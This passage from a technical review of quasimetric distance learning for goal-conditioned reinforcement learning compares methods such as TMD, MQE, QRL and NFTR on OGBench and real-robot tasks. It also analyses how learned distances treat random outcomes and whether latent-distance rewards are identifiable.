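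- **Backup.** For a target d′ = d(s′, g) − log γ, the network minimises exp(d − d′) − d. When d′ varies between samples, the best d is −log E[e^(−d′)], exactly as the backup requires.

The unusual form of the backup loss helps with distant goals. For these goals, e^(−d) is close to zero, so ordinary losses on e^(−d) produce almost no gradient. In a maze with random teleporters, TMD succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with this loss, compared with 16.1% with squared error and 15.1% with cross-entropy.

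TMD's version of the MRN head drops the symmetric norm and keeps only the one-way terms. With the norm, d(s, (s, a)) could be zero only if the state-action pair had the same vector as the state. If the distance were zero for every action in that state, all of them would share one vector and the network could not rank them. Without the norm, the distance is zero whenever every component of the pair's vector is at least as large as the state's, so different actions can have different vectors.

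The total loss is

contrastive loss + ζ × (action-invariance loss + backup loss).

The theorem requires the conditions to hold exactly, so ζ should grow during training until the contrastive loss no longer matters. Myers and colleagues instead fix it at 0.01 in medium-sized mazes and 0.1 elsewhere. The contrastive loss, which pulls the learned distance towards the recorded agent's, therefore keeps ten to a hundred times the weight of the other two losses. On some datasets, they also apply the backup only to goals from the same recording as the state. Fixed recordings of a robot also cannot cover every state and action. The trained distance is therefore a compromise between the recorded agent's distance and the optimal one, and the theorem doesn't establish how close it is to the optimal one. Myers and colleagues choose ζ by how much stitching and randomness they expect, and leave a more principled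 choice to future work.

### Results on OGBench

Myers and colleagues tested TMD on 16 OGBench datasets, with five goals per dataset and six training runs. They ran TMD and CMD themselves and took the other scores from the benchmark's published results. GCIVL, in the last column, learns a value function from one-step backups with a loss that favours better outcomes, but doesn't constrain the values to form a quasimetric. The scores are success rates in percent.

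| Task and recordings | TMD | CMD | Contrastive RL | QRL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, short pieces | 68.5 | 64.8 | 36.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Humanoid, large maze, short pieces | 23.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, short pieces | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long journeys | 81.5 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 74.6 | 15.7 |
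| Four-legged robot, teleport maze, exploration | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Point mass, teleport maze, short pieces | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Robot arm, several objects, noisy | 19.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 26.4 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 40.1 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

TMD had the highest score on 10 of the 16 datasets. Its advantage over CMD was largest where the recorded behaviour was least useful to copy. In the teleport maze with exploratory recordings, CMD almost never reached the goal, while TMD reached it in half of its attempts. In the four-legged robot's large maze, TMD did slightly worse than CMD and contrastive RL when the recordings contained long, purposeful journeys.

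TMD's losses to GCIVL are harder for the theory to explain. The point-mass teleport maze combines random outcomes with stitching, which TMD is meant to handle, yet GCIVL succeeded about 1.5 times as often with an unconstrained value function. Even plain imitation scored 31.5%. The comparison also leaves out HIQL, which scored 89% in the medium humanoid maze with long journeys, well above TMD's 64.6%.

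Myers and colleagues removed TMD's parts one at a time in the same point-mass teleport maze:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full TMD | 29.3% |
| Backup loss also adjusts the target | 18.7% |
| No backup loss | 18.5% |
| No action-invariance loss | 13.3% |
| No contrastive loss | 9.8% |

Both added conditions help, but removing the contrastive loss caused the largest drop in performance. This is consistent with the fact that some useless distances satisfy all the other conditions. However, the evidence comes from a single dataset, on which TMD was not the best method.

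### From nearby goals to distant ones

Short recordings pose a second difficulty besides poor actions, because the test goals are farther away than any recording reaches. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach define horizon generalisation as the property that a policy optimal for all goals within some distance c is also optimal for goals at any distance. They derive it from planning invariance, which means the policy takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the way there.

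The proof starts by assuming that the policy is optimal for every goal within distance c. A goal up to 2c away has a waypoint within c, and the policy takes the same action towards the goal as towards the waypoint. The policy is therefore optimal within 2c, and by the same argument within 4c, 8c and so on.

This argument works only if some waypoint w lies exactly on the way, so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), and the triangle inequality alone doesn't guarantee one. For example, capping a correct distance at 10 steps leaves it a quasimetric and still correct for nearby goals, but makes all distant goals look equally far away, whichever action the agent takes. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach avoid this problem by defining their policy with the true successor distance. A trained network isn't guaranteed to match that distance, so its loss must also push long distances up. QRL does this directly, while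 CMD and TMD do it through negative pairs.

Real policies lose some reliability each time the distance doubles. If η is the fraction of the success rate that survives each doubling, the total range over which a policy is useful can be measured by adding up its success rates over all distances. In units of the distance at which it always succeeds, the sum is at least

1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …,

which is finite when η is below one half and infinite otherwise. The results described earlier put contrastive agents with a Euclidean critic right on the boundary and CMD-1 well above it. An infinite sum does not make the agent dependable at long range. With η = 0.8, three doublings reduce a perfect success rate to 51% and ten reduce it to 11%.

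Planning invariance alone is not enough for a policy to reach distant goals. A policy that acted at random was planning invariant, because waypoints made no difference to it, but it often failed to reach even nearby goals, so it had no reliable short-range behaviour to extend to longer distances.

### Looking more than one step ahead

TMD's backup looks one step ahead and relies on the contrastive loss for longer journeys. Multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE) drops the contrastive loss and lengthens the backup. The method first appeared in November 2025 in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, and Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances*, published it under a new title. Its backup trains the network towards

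e^(−d((s, a), g)) = E[γᵏ e^(−d(w, g))],

where w is the state k steps later in the same recording. In most experiments, k is 1 for a fifth of the samples. Otherwise MQE draws it from a geometric distribution averaging about 20 steps, with a cap so that w never comes after the goal sampled from that recording. When w is the goal itself, the target is simply γᵏ, an observed travel time that involves no estimate.

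Longer steps reintroduce the recorded agent's mistakes. In the four-state example, a two-step target from state 1 reaches state 4 only a tenth of the time, so its average is 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. Once the distances for states 2 and 3 are correct, a one-step target from those states gives 0.81. An even mixture of the two averages 0.446, or a distance of 0.809, compared with the optimal 0.211. MQE's theorem is correspondingly weaker than TMD's. It applies to a finite table of states with full coverage and guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy.

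MQE also enforces action invariance, but its penalty, (e^(−d) − 1)², hardly penalises small violations. This tolerance is necessary because MQE's head, as printed, includes the symmetric norm, so exact action invariance would make all actions in a state identical.

The experiments covered 19 OGBench datasets with five goals each, using eight training runs for tasks with numerical states and four for tasks with camera images. They included a new "colossal" maze, 50% larger in each dimension than the giant one. Crossing it takes up to 4,000 steps, but the pieces used for training there were only 4 metres long.

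| Task and recordings | MQE | TMD | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze, short pieces | 59.2% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short pieces | 26.5% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Four-legged robot, colossal maze, short pieces | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robot arm, several objects, noisy | 30.8% | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Robot arm, two cubes, noisy camera images | 25.9% | 14.2% | 59.4% |
| Robot arm, button puzzle, camera images | 17.9% | 9.8% | 60.1% |

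MQE averaged 36.3% over all 19 datasets, compared with 18.7% for HIQL and 13.0% for TMD. The averages for CMD, contrastive RL and QRL are less trustworthy, because their scores on two robot-arm datasets are identical to those from a humanoid maze. HIQL still scored much higher on most of the robot-arm tasks with camera images.

The gain depends on mixing short and long steps. In the giant humanoid maze, MQE never succeeded when k was always 1 and succeeded in 1.7% of attempts when k was always 50. Drawing k from the geometric distribution alone raised success to 22.1%, and adding the extra one-step samples raised it to 26.5%. Removing or replacing the action-invariance penalty cut success to between 7.9% and 11.3%.

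A test on a real robot arm asked for sequences that the recordings never showed. The recordings contained single manipulations, such as putting one object on a plate, and the robot received one image of the finished scene. The comparison included TRA, which combines contrastive representations with imitation, and GCIQL, a form of Q-learning. Each method had 15 attempts at each task:

| Task | MQE | TRA | GCIQL |
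|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer and put an object inside | 5 | 1 | 0 |

MQE's lead was clearest with two objects. It succeeded twice with four objects, so such long combinations are possible, but two successes are too few to estimate the success rate.

Zemtsov and colleagues criticise MQE for making stronger assumptions about the shape of the value function than ordinary one-step methods do, and say that it can be sensitive when the quasimetric assumption doesn't fit. The assumption holds for the optimal distances MQE ultimately aims to learn, because these always obey the triangle inequality. The distances measured along the way are a more likely source of error, because MQE's targets follow recorded behaviour for many steps, and recordings pooled from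 several policies can yield distances that violate the inequality. Zemtsov and colleagues, who propose a rival method, criticise MQE in one sentence of an appendix and don't run an experiment that isolates the problem.

Their benchmark results are consistent with the criticism but don't establish it. In the large humanoid maze with short pieces, MQE succeeded in 18% of attempts, HIQL in 32% and their two-level method in 48%. In a teleport maze for the four-legged robot with long journeys, MQE succeeded in 49% and their method in 51%. The two-level methods also divide a long route into subgoals, which could explain the humanoid result even if the quasimetric assumption fits.

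## What do these distances say when outcomes are random?

The successor distance accounts for random outcomes, but QRL's objective does not. The difference shows in a choice between a gamble and a safe route. The gamble reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a permanent dead end, while the safe route takes longer but always reaches the goal. The last column of the table gives the length of safe route that each measure rates as equal to the gamble.

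| Measure | Value for the gamble | Equivalent safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hitting time | infinite | none |
| Successor distance, γ = 0.99 | 0.703 | about 70 steps |
| Successor distance, γ = 0.999 | 0.694 | about 694 steps |
| QRL's distance | 1 | 1 step |

Half of all attempts at the gamble never reach the goal, so the expected number of steps is infinite. An agent that minimises expected steps will choose any safe route, even one of a million steps, over the gamble.

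For the successor distance with γ = 0.99, E[γᵀ] is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and −log 0.495 is 0.703. Each certain step adds −log 0.99, or about 0.01005, to the distance, so the gamble is equivalent to about 70 certain steps. The agent takes a safe route of up to 69 steps and gambles if the route is longer.

Because QRL's constraint applies to each recorded step separately, one recorded success puts the goal at distance 1, whether the action works half the time or one time in a thousand. The failures only limit the distance to the dead end. These distances alone don't determine which action a QRL agent takes, because its model of the next state predicts a single vector for each action. When outcomes vary, that prediction is some compromise between them, and QRL's theory doesn't cover this case.

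### The price of a failure

A one-step gamble that succeeds with probability p is equivalent to a safe route of n steps when γⁿ = pγ, which gives

n = 1 + log p / log γ.

If p = γ, then n = 2. A 1% chance of permanent failure therefore increases the distance exactly as much as one extra step when γ = 0.99, as does a 0.1% chance when γ = 0.999.

These trade-offs make sense if the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, because a long safe route is then risky too. They can be badly wrong for an agent with a fixed time limit. Given 1,000 steps, a safe route of 200 steps always succeeds, but at γ = 0.99 its value is only 0.134, so the agent prefers the gamble, which fails half the time. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this choice, but the problem returns on longer routes. At γ = 0.999, a 4,000-step route that always succeeds, about the longest journey in the colossal maze, has a value of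 0.018, so the agent would rather take a one-step gamble with a 2% chance of success.

The successor distance treats random arrival times the same way as a common objective, in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. With discounting, the total reward is −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so ranking actions by its average is the same as ranking them by E[γᵀ]. At γ = 0.99, the gamble again counts as 70 steps.

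Discounting also affects choices between routes that are certain to arrive. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that E[γᵀ] is at least γ raised to the power E[T], with equality only when the arrival time never varies. They also bound the gap above and below by multiples of the variance of T. Dividing the successor distance by −log γ converts it into steps, and when the variation is small the result is approximately

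E[T] − ½ (−log γ) Var(T).

The minus sign means that, between routes with the same average length, the agent prefers the more variable one. Suppose a route takes either 1 step or 199 steps, with equal probability. Its average is 100 steps, but its distance under the exact formula is 57 steps at γ = 0.99 and 95 steps at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, this preference disappears and the penalty for any chance of never reaching the goal grows without limit, so the distance in steps approaches the expected hitting time.

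### Are expected hitting times quasimetrics?

In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers and colleagues write that defining distance as a hitting time breaks down when transitions are random. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' theorem that optimal costs are always quasimetrics. Liu and colleagues point out that if each step costs 1, the optimal cost is the smallest expected hitting time.

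Wang and colleagues are right about the triangle inequality itself. Chebotarev and Deza (2018), in *Hitting Time Quasi-metric and Its Forest Representation*, cite the standard result that the expected hitting time, or mean first-passage time, is a quasimetric for a random walk on finitely many states that can eventually get from any state to any other. The triangle inequality holds with equality under the same bottleneck condition as for the successor distance.

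Durugkar and colleagues also describe the expected number of steps under a policy as a quasimetric, but their definition lets the policy depend on the goal. Wang and colleagues' three-state ring is therefore a counterexample to this claim, unless the policy is optimal.

Expected hitting times satisfy the triangle inequality even when some of them are infinite. If both legs of a journey have finite expected times, the agent is certain to reach w and then certain to reach g, so the direct expected time is finite too. But infinite distances can't be compared. An action that fails permanently once in a million attempts and one that succeeds once in a million attempts both have an infinite expected hitting time. If a robot might break on any route, every route has an infinite distance. Myers and colleagues are right that expected hitting times are unsuitable for such settings. The successor distance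 solves this problem by restoring finite distances, though the triangle inequality already held without it.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Some learned distances violate the triangle inequality. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) analyses a common method that trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states in a recorded run. The training pairs come only from runs that reached the second state, so the network learns the average time of successful runs.

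Akella compared a one-step gamble with a guaranteed two-step route. The network learns a distance of 1 for the gamble and 2 for the safe route, regardless of the gamble's chance of success. If that chance is 0.1 and each step gives a reward of −1, discounted at γ = 0.99, the expected return is −90.1 for the gamble and −1.99 for the safe route. An agent that follows the learned distances still chooses the gamble, and its loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

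In another of Akella's examples, the average length of successful runs violates the triangle inequality. From state 1, the agent moves to state 2 with probability p and otherwise takes a longer route that reaches state 6 in three steps. From state 2, it reaches state 6 in one step with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap. Successful runs from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 6 each average one step, since runs that end in the trap are left out. These averages add up to 2, but with p = 0.5, successful runs from 1 to 6 average 2.67 steps because some take the longer route.

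Myers and colleagues cite this thesis as evidence that hitting times violate the triangle inequality. It supports a narrower claim, since it also notes that optimal values obey the inequality. The violation comes from averaging over successful runs alone.

Akella addresses this by estimating the probability that the agent is at the goal after each number of steps. These probabilities must not be forced to add up to 1. Suppose one action puts the agent at the goal after one step with probability 0.01 and never afterwards, while another is certain to put it there at every step. Forcing each action's probabilities to add up to 1 gives the first action a distance of 1 and the second a larger distance, even though the second is a hundred times more likely to succeed. With separate probabilities, Akella's agents outperform basic contrastive RL on all but the easiest simulated robot tasks.

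Ordinary contrastive learning also takes account of failures, though less directly, through its negative pairs.

### Treating luck as a choice

QRL errs for a different reason. It includes every recorded step but assumes the agent can make each one happen at will. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* describes the resulting graph as a determinization of the decision process, meaning a version in which the agent chooses the outcome as well as the action.

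*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) works out the consequences for Transitive RL, a method that estimates the value of a long journey by multiplying the values of two shorter ones. If every possible step appears in the data, the estimates converge to γ raised to the length of the luckiest route. They equal the true optimal value only if some policy is certain to reach the goal in that minimum number of steps. Otherwise they are too high, and more data doesn't correct them. The proof concerns Transitive RL, but QRL's ideal solution contains the same error, because the largest distance that satisfies its constraints is also the length of the luckiest route.

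In their example, a teleporter sends the agent with equal probability to A, which is one step from the goal, or to B, which is ten steps from it. The luckiest route takes 2 steps, the expected time is 6.5 steps, and the successor distance at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to 6.4 steps. The error comes from the single step from the teleporter to A, which the method values as if the agent could choose it. Multiplying two correct values would not cause an overestimate here, because the triangle inequality still holds when outcomes are random.

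Their own method, GTRL, adds a one-step backup that averages over the recorded outcomes. It also corrects a bias in how training goals are chosen. A goal taken from later in the same recording comes after the random outcome, so lucky outcomes are overrepresented among the steps that lead to it. GTRL gives a step less weight if its outcome was better than the action's average.

On four datasets from mazes with a random teleporter, GTRL succeeded in 42.2% of attempts, Transitive RL in 32.5% and QRL in 14.2%. QRL also averaged only 12.2% on ten deterministic tasks, so randomness can't fully explain its low score. For a point mass trained on short pieces of trajectories, QRL reached 84% in a large deterministic maze and 12% in the teleport maze. This is stronger evidence that randomness hurts QRL, though the maze layouts also differ. A suitable target doesn't guarantee good results, since TMD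 aims for the optimal successor distance but scored between 11% and 29% on the same four tasks in a separate comparison by Bao and colleagues.

### Giving lucky subgoals less weight

Bao and colleagues designed NFTR's penalty on detours to reduce how much an agent favors subgoals that were reached by luck. NFTR modifies HIQL, whose upper level learns to propose subgoals by imitating the states that agents in the dataset reached 25 steps later. HIQL gives more weight to a subgoal if it has a higher value than the current state. A subgoal just beyond a lucky teleport therefore gets a large weight, even though the agent can't choose to arrive there.

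NFTR subtracts the penalty from the logarithm of this weight:

log weight = α [V(w, g) − V(s, g)] − κ [d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g)].

The second bracket is the triangle slack, the extra distance added by going through w. The settings α and κ control the strength of the two terms. A separate MRN network supplies d, so the penalty can only reduce a weight.

With a perfect successor distance, the slack depends on the chance of missing w, regardless of whether missing it would be good or bad. In the teleporter example, the lucky destination A has a slack of 0.649 and the unlucky destination B has 0.739. The penalty lowers both weights relative to waypoints the agent can reliably reach, but it doesn't correct the preference for A over B.

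It can also miss a gamble entirely. Suppose an action leads to w with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end, and the goal is one step beyond w. If there is no other route, every successful run passes through w, so w has zero slack. Adding a safe route of 50 steps raises the slack to 0.211 at γ = 0.99. If the safe route takes 200 steps, the slack is zero again, because the gamble gives the shorter successor distance. The penalty therefore depends on how γ weighs risk against delay. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that zero slack doesn't rule out luck. They also state in their appendix that positive slack means a subgoal is off the optimal path, but A is a counterexample, since the agent passes through it on half of its optimal runs.

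To test whether the learned slack detects luck in practice, Bao and colleagues measured repeatability without relying on any learned value. They returned the simulator to the start of each recorded 25-step segment and replayed the same actions. For each segment, the endpoints were about 15 units apart if it used a teleporter and within 0.02 units of one another if it was an ordinary segment.

On all four datasets, slack tended to be higher for unrepeatable segments than for repeatable ones. The tenth of segments with the highest slack contained 1.77 to 2.70 times as many teleports as the average. When an unrepeatable subgoal was randomly paired with a repeatable one and both appeared nearby, the unrepeatable one had the higher slack about 78% of the time on one dataset and 81% on another, compared with 50% by chance. Where the penalty was active, it reduced the weight of teleport subgoals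 by 31% to 34% relative to ordinary subgoals of equal advantage.

Most of NFTR's improvement comes instead from how it represents likely subgoals. HIQL's upper level uses a single Gaussian, or bell-shaped cluster. If the recorded agents used two corridors, the centre of that cluster may lie in the wall between them. NFTR replaces the Gaussian with a normalising flow, a network that can represent several separate clusters. The table shows success rates averaged over the four teleport datasets.

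| Subgoal model | Slack penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 27.2% |
| Gaussian | trained distance | 31.6% |
| Flow | none | 44.5% |
| Flow | untrained distance | 45.9% |
| Flow | trained distance | 47.9% |

The flow alone adds 17 points, and the trained distance with its penalty adds another 3. The slack doesn't account for all of those 3 points, because the full method used κ = 0 on one of the four datasets. Bao and colleagues also attribute most of the gain to the flow.

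When they used the weight to reward subgoals for reducing the distance to the goal, instead of penalising slack, the average was 44.0%, slightly below the flow without any distance. They explain that a teleporter reduces the distance faster than anything else, so this reward favours the lucky jumps that the penalty is meant to discourage.

The best value of κ varied widely, and Bao and colleagues tuned it for each environment. On exploratory recordings from the four-legged robot's teleport maze, raising κ from 0 to 5 increased success from 14.2% to 26.1%. In a medium maze without teleporters, the same change reduced success from 81.0% to 31.0%. The largest gain was in moving a single cube with a robot arm, where κ = 2 raised success from 22.2% to 47.1%. That task is deterministic, so κ must help there in some way other than filtering out lucky outcomes, perhaps by discouraging detours.

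## Does metric structure make a latent-distance reward better identified?

A latent-distance reward is not identified if several distances fit the recordings equally well. The distance the agent is rewarded for reducing then depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the network's random starting weights. The recordings may not determine an offset for each goal, the coordinates of the learned vectors, the kind of distance, or the distance between states that no recording connects. Requiring the distance to be a quasimetric can determine the offset, but it does little to determine which kind of distance the network learns.

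### The offset for each goal

TMD uses −d as its critic, and its backward loss ignores any function of the goal. If we leave actions aside, a perfect fit therefore gives

d(s, g) = k(g) − log p(g | s),

where the loss puts no restriction on k(g). In their 2025 paper, Myers and colleagues argue that only one choice of k(g) makes d a quasimetric. To see why, set s = g. The distance from g to itself must be zero, so k(g) = log p(g | g), and d is the successor distance of the behaviour policy.

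Lemma 4.1 of *Learning Temporal Distances* uses the same idea for CMD-1, whose critic is f(s, g) = c(g) − d(s, g). The difference f(g, g) − f(s, g) equals d(s, g), because c(g) cancels and d(g, g) = 0.

Both arguments rely on the identity property, and the triangle inequality could not replace it. Suppose we add an extra amount e(g) ≥ 0 to every distance that ends at g, including the one from g to itself. Then

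d(s, g) + e(g) ≤ [d(s, w) + e(w)] + [d(w, g) + e(g)],

so the triangle inequality still holds. Squared Euclidean distance is the opposite case. It violates the triangle inequality, but it is zero from every point to itself, so it would fix the offset just as well wherever it could fit the data.

The identity property also needs suitable training data to identify the distance. If we add e(g) to d(s, g) only when s ≠ g and keep d(g, g) = 0, the result is still a quasimetric, and c(g) in CMD-1 can absorb e(g). The critic's score then changes only when the start and the goal are the same state, so training has to include such pairs to rule out e(g). Pairs with zero delay always qualify, and they make up 1% of positive pairs at γ = 0.99. In a continuous space, states very close to the goal can also rule out e(g), because a continuous network can't jump from zero to e(g) right beside the goal.

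The argument has a further gap because TMD's contrastive loss never uses d(g, g). It uses d((g, a), g), the distance from a state–action pair to a state, which the identity property does not require to be zero. In the earlier example with two actions at the goal, one action stays at g, the other leaves permanently, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. At γ = 0.9, the occupancy of g starting from g is 0.182 on average, but 0.264 if the agent first chooses to stay. The successor distance from (g, stay) to g would be log(0.182/0.264) = −0.372, but a quasimetric cannot be negative. A perfect fit must therefore make every distance to g at least 0.372 too long. Any larger offset fits equally well, because a flexible enough quasimetric network can make the distances that the loss never uses as long as necessary.

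TMD's one-step backup can close this gap. If an action leads straight to g, the backup uses d(g, g) = 0 to set the action's distance to −log γ. CMD-1 has no backup and cannot fit the two-action example exactly, because it places each of (g, stay) and (g, leave) at distance zero from itself, when their scores should differ.

### The coordinates

An inner-product critic φᵀψ has a much larger freedom. Multiplying every φ by an invertible matrix A and every ψ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the scores the same:

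(Aφ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀψ) = φᵀψ.

Straight-line distances between the vectors do change. If ψ(g) = (1, 1), ψ(x) = (2, 1) and ψ(y) = (1, 3), then state x is at distance 1 from g and state y is at distance 2. Stretching the first axis of ψ by a factor of 10 and shrinking the second to a tenth, while doing the reverse to φ, leaves every score the same but puts x at distance 10 from g and y at distance 0.2. An agent rewarded for being close to g in this space would prefer x under the first network and y under the second, although both fit the recordings equally well.

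*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that describes this freedom exactly. The theorem covers models that use inner products to assign probabilities to several possible answers, as the forward InfoNCE loss does. If two such models give the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, then a matrix A relates their φ vectors, and its inverse transpose relates their ψ vectors after a fixed reference vector is subtracted. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved an earlier version.

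The theorem requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, which never happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have almost the same probabilities while no linear map relates their vectors. Their construction rearranges the answer vectors and then lengthens them until both models are nearly certain of the same answer. They found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A goal-reaching critic usually faces many possible futures from each state, so this construction may not apply. But a low loss alone still doesn't guarantee that two training runs agree even up to a linear map.

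The same problem affects other uses of learned vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the angle between two vectors can be arbitrary even when the data fix their inner products. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that training the vectors to have length 1 removes the freedom to rescale axes. But this limits a contrastive critic, because vectors of fixed length have bounded inner products, while the log ratio of a rarely reached goal can be arbitrarily negative.

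A world model's latent distances can also change without affecting its predictions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* considers a model that predicts every next latent vector perfectly. If the directions from a state to two goals are linearly independent, there are two linear changes of coordinates that keep the predictions perfect, but one makes the first goal closer and the other makes the second closer. The result holds even in a reversible environment, where a symmetric distance would otherwise be suitable.

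A quasimetric head avoids the problem because the loss depends on the distances themselves. If the loss has a single best distance function, every perfectly trained network computes the same reward, even if the networks' coordinates differ. In IQE, for example, duplicating a column within a row leaves every distance unchanged, because overlapping intervals count once, but it increases the straight-line distance between vectors that differ in that column. A planner that used straight-line distance instead of the head would still have the original problem.

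*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) applies the same principle to decoders, networks that generate data from latent vectors. Each decoder maps its latent space onto a curved surface of possible images. Two decoders can produce the same surface from very different coordinates, but the shortest path along the surface between two images has the same length for both. Straight-line latent distance is identified only if the surface is flat. The paper tests this by training 30 models from different random starts on each of two image datasets and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of images. On both datasets, distances along the surface varied less between models than straight-line distances did, although the models for one dataset did not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

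Syrota and colleagues also point out that an identified distance can be useless. For example, the distance that equals 1 between any two different points is the same in every coordinate system but contains no information about which points are similar.

### When contrastive learning recovers the hidden state

Nielsen and colleagues compare two trained networks. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this comparison from the stronger aim of recovering the hidden variables that generated the data, such as the position of a robot seen through a camera.

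Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, prove a result of the stronger kind for critics that closely resemble CMD-1's. They assume that a hidden state s has a partner s̃ with probability

p(s̃ | s) = Q(s̃) e^(−d(s, s̃)) / Z(s).

Discounted occupancy already has this form, because p(g | s) = p(g | g) e^(−d(s, g)). Here Q(g) is p(g | g), the occupancy of g starting from g, and Z is 1. Matthes and colleagues add a learned function of the partner to the critic, and at the optimum this function matches CMD-1's c(g). Omitting this function from a forward loss amounts to assuming that p(g | g) = p(g), meaning that an agent already at g is no more likely than average to be there later.

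Under the theorem's assumptions, a perfectly trained encoder preserves the distances between hidden states and recovers the states themselves up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). In tests with ten hidden variables, the correlation between recovered and true variables was usually above 95%, and 82% in the worst case. But the theorem requires the researcher to know the formula for the distance d in advance, and d must be symmetric, so the theorem does not cover a learned quasimetric.

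Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) study a different method, also called Contrastive Successor Features, in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. It gives the agent a random direction z, called a skill, and rewards it for moving its learned features in that direction. A critic learns to infer z from the change φ(o′) − φ(o) between consecutive observations. They prove that if the skills are diverse enough and the changes follow a particular distribution on a sphere, the learned changes equal the true changes in state up to a linear map. This map is unknown and can stretch one axis more than another, so the theorem doesn't identify straight-line distance.

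Identifying straight-line distance requires recovering the hidden state up to a rotation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies LeJEPA, a method that gives related observations similar vectors while keeping the overall distribution of vectors Gaussian. *DSReg* (2026) summarises the paper's theorem as showing that these two requirements recover the hidden state up to a rotation if that state follows Gaussian dynamics. A planner whose costs don't change under rotation then performs equally well in the learned space and the true one. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that squared distance to a goal is such a cost.

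According to *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026), the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this framework guarantees linear recovery in a Euclidean space. Joint angles and directions of travel wrap around, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Even when the theorem applies, it identifies only the straight-line distance between hidden states, which doesn't account for walls.

### Which distance the network learns

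The quasimetric axioms do little to determine which distance is correct. Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some environment, so the axioms alone don't rule out any goal-reaching task. Even the uninformative distance that equals 1 between any two distinct states is correct in an environment where the agent can jump to any state in one step.

For a single goal, the axioms are weaker still. Take any function v(s) that is never negative and equals zero at the goal. The formula

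d(x, y) = max(v(x) − v(y), 0)

defines a quasimetric with d(s, g) = v(s). A reward for reaching one goal could therefore take almost any form without breaking an axiom.

The choice between quasimetrics comes from the data, the training objective and decisions by the researcher:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | The recorded agent takes the right action one time in ten, or always | 2.408 or 0.105 at γ = 0.9 |
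| Discount | A one-step gamble that fails half the time, against a certain route of 100 steps | The gamble is closer at γ = 0.99, the safe route at γ = 0.999 |
| Cost of a step | Six steps uphill, against ten on the flat | The hill is closer if every step costs 1, the flat route if uphill steps cost 2 |
| Encoder | The robot arm is at the marked spot without the puck | Far from the goal if the encoder records the puck, zero if it doesn't |

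Every distance in the table can belong to a valid quasimetric. Contrastive learning is meant to recover the behaviour policy's distance, while QRL is meant to recover the shortest-path distance. Each objective can have a unique solution, so an agent's reward may be fully identified and still measure something other than what its designer wanted.

### Missing and inconsistent recordings

The triangle inequality helps identify distances between states that no recording connects. Suppose a network has learned d(s, w) = 4 and d(w, g) = 3. Then d(s, g) can be at most 7. If it has also learned d(s, u) = 10 and d(g, u) = 6, then d(s, g) must be at least 4, because otherwise the path from s to u through g would be shorter than 10. Without this constraint, the network could assign the unseen pair any value.

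The training objective determines which distance in the range from 4 to 7 is learned. QRL and the contrastive losses push unconnected states apart, so the learned distance is 7, the length of the shortest known chain. This solution is unique, but it is too long if a shortcut exists that is missing from the data.

Pooled recordings can be inconsistent as well as incomplete. In the earlier data, where some recordings run from A to B and others from B to C, no quasimetric matches all the measured log ratios. The best fit is then a compromise, and it depends on how often training samples each starting state. For the backward loss with a very large batch, solving for the best fit gives a distance from B to C of

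log [(1 + 0.9ρ) / 0.45],

where ρ is the number of training pairs that start at A for each one that starts at B. The distance from A to B is 0.105 whatever the value of ρ.

| Pairs from A per pair from B | B to C, log ratio in the data | B to C, best quasimetric | A to C, best quasimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.799 | 1.440 | 1.546 |
| 10 | 0.799 | 3.101 | 3.206 |

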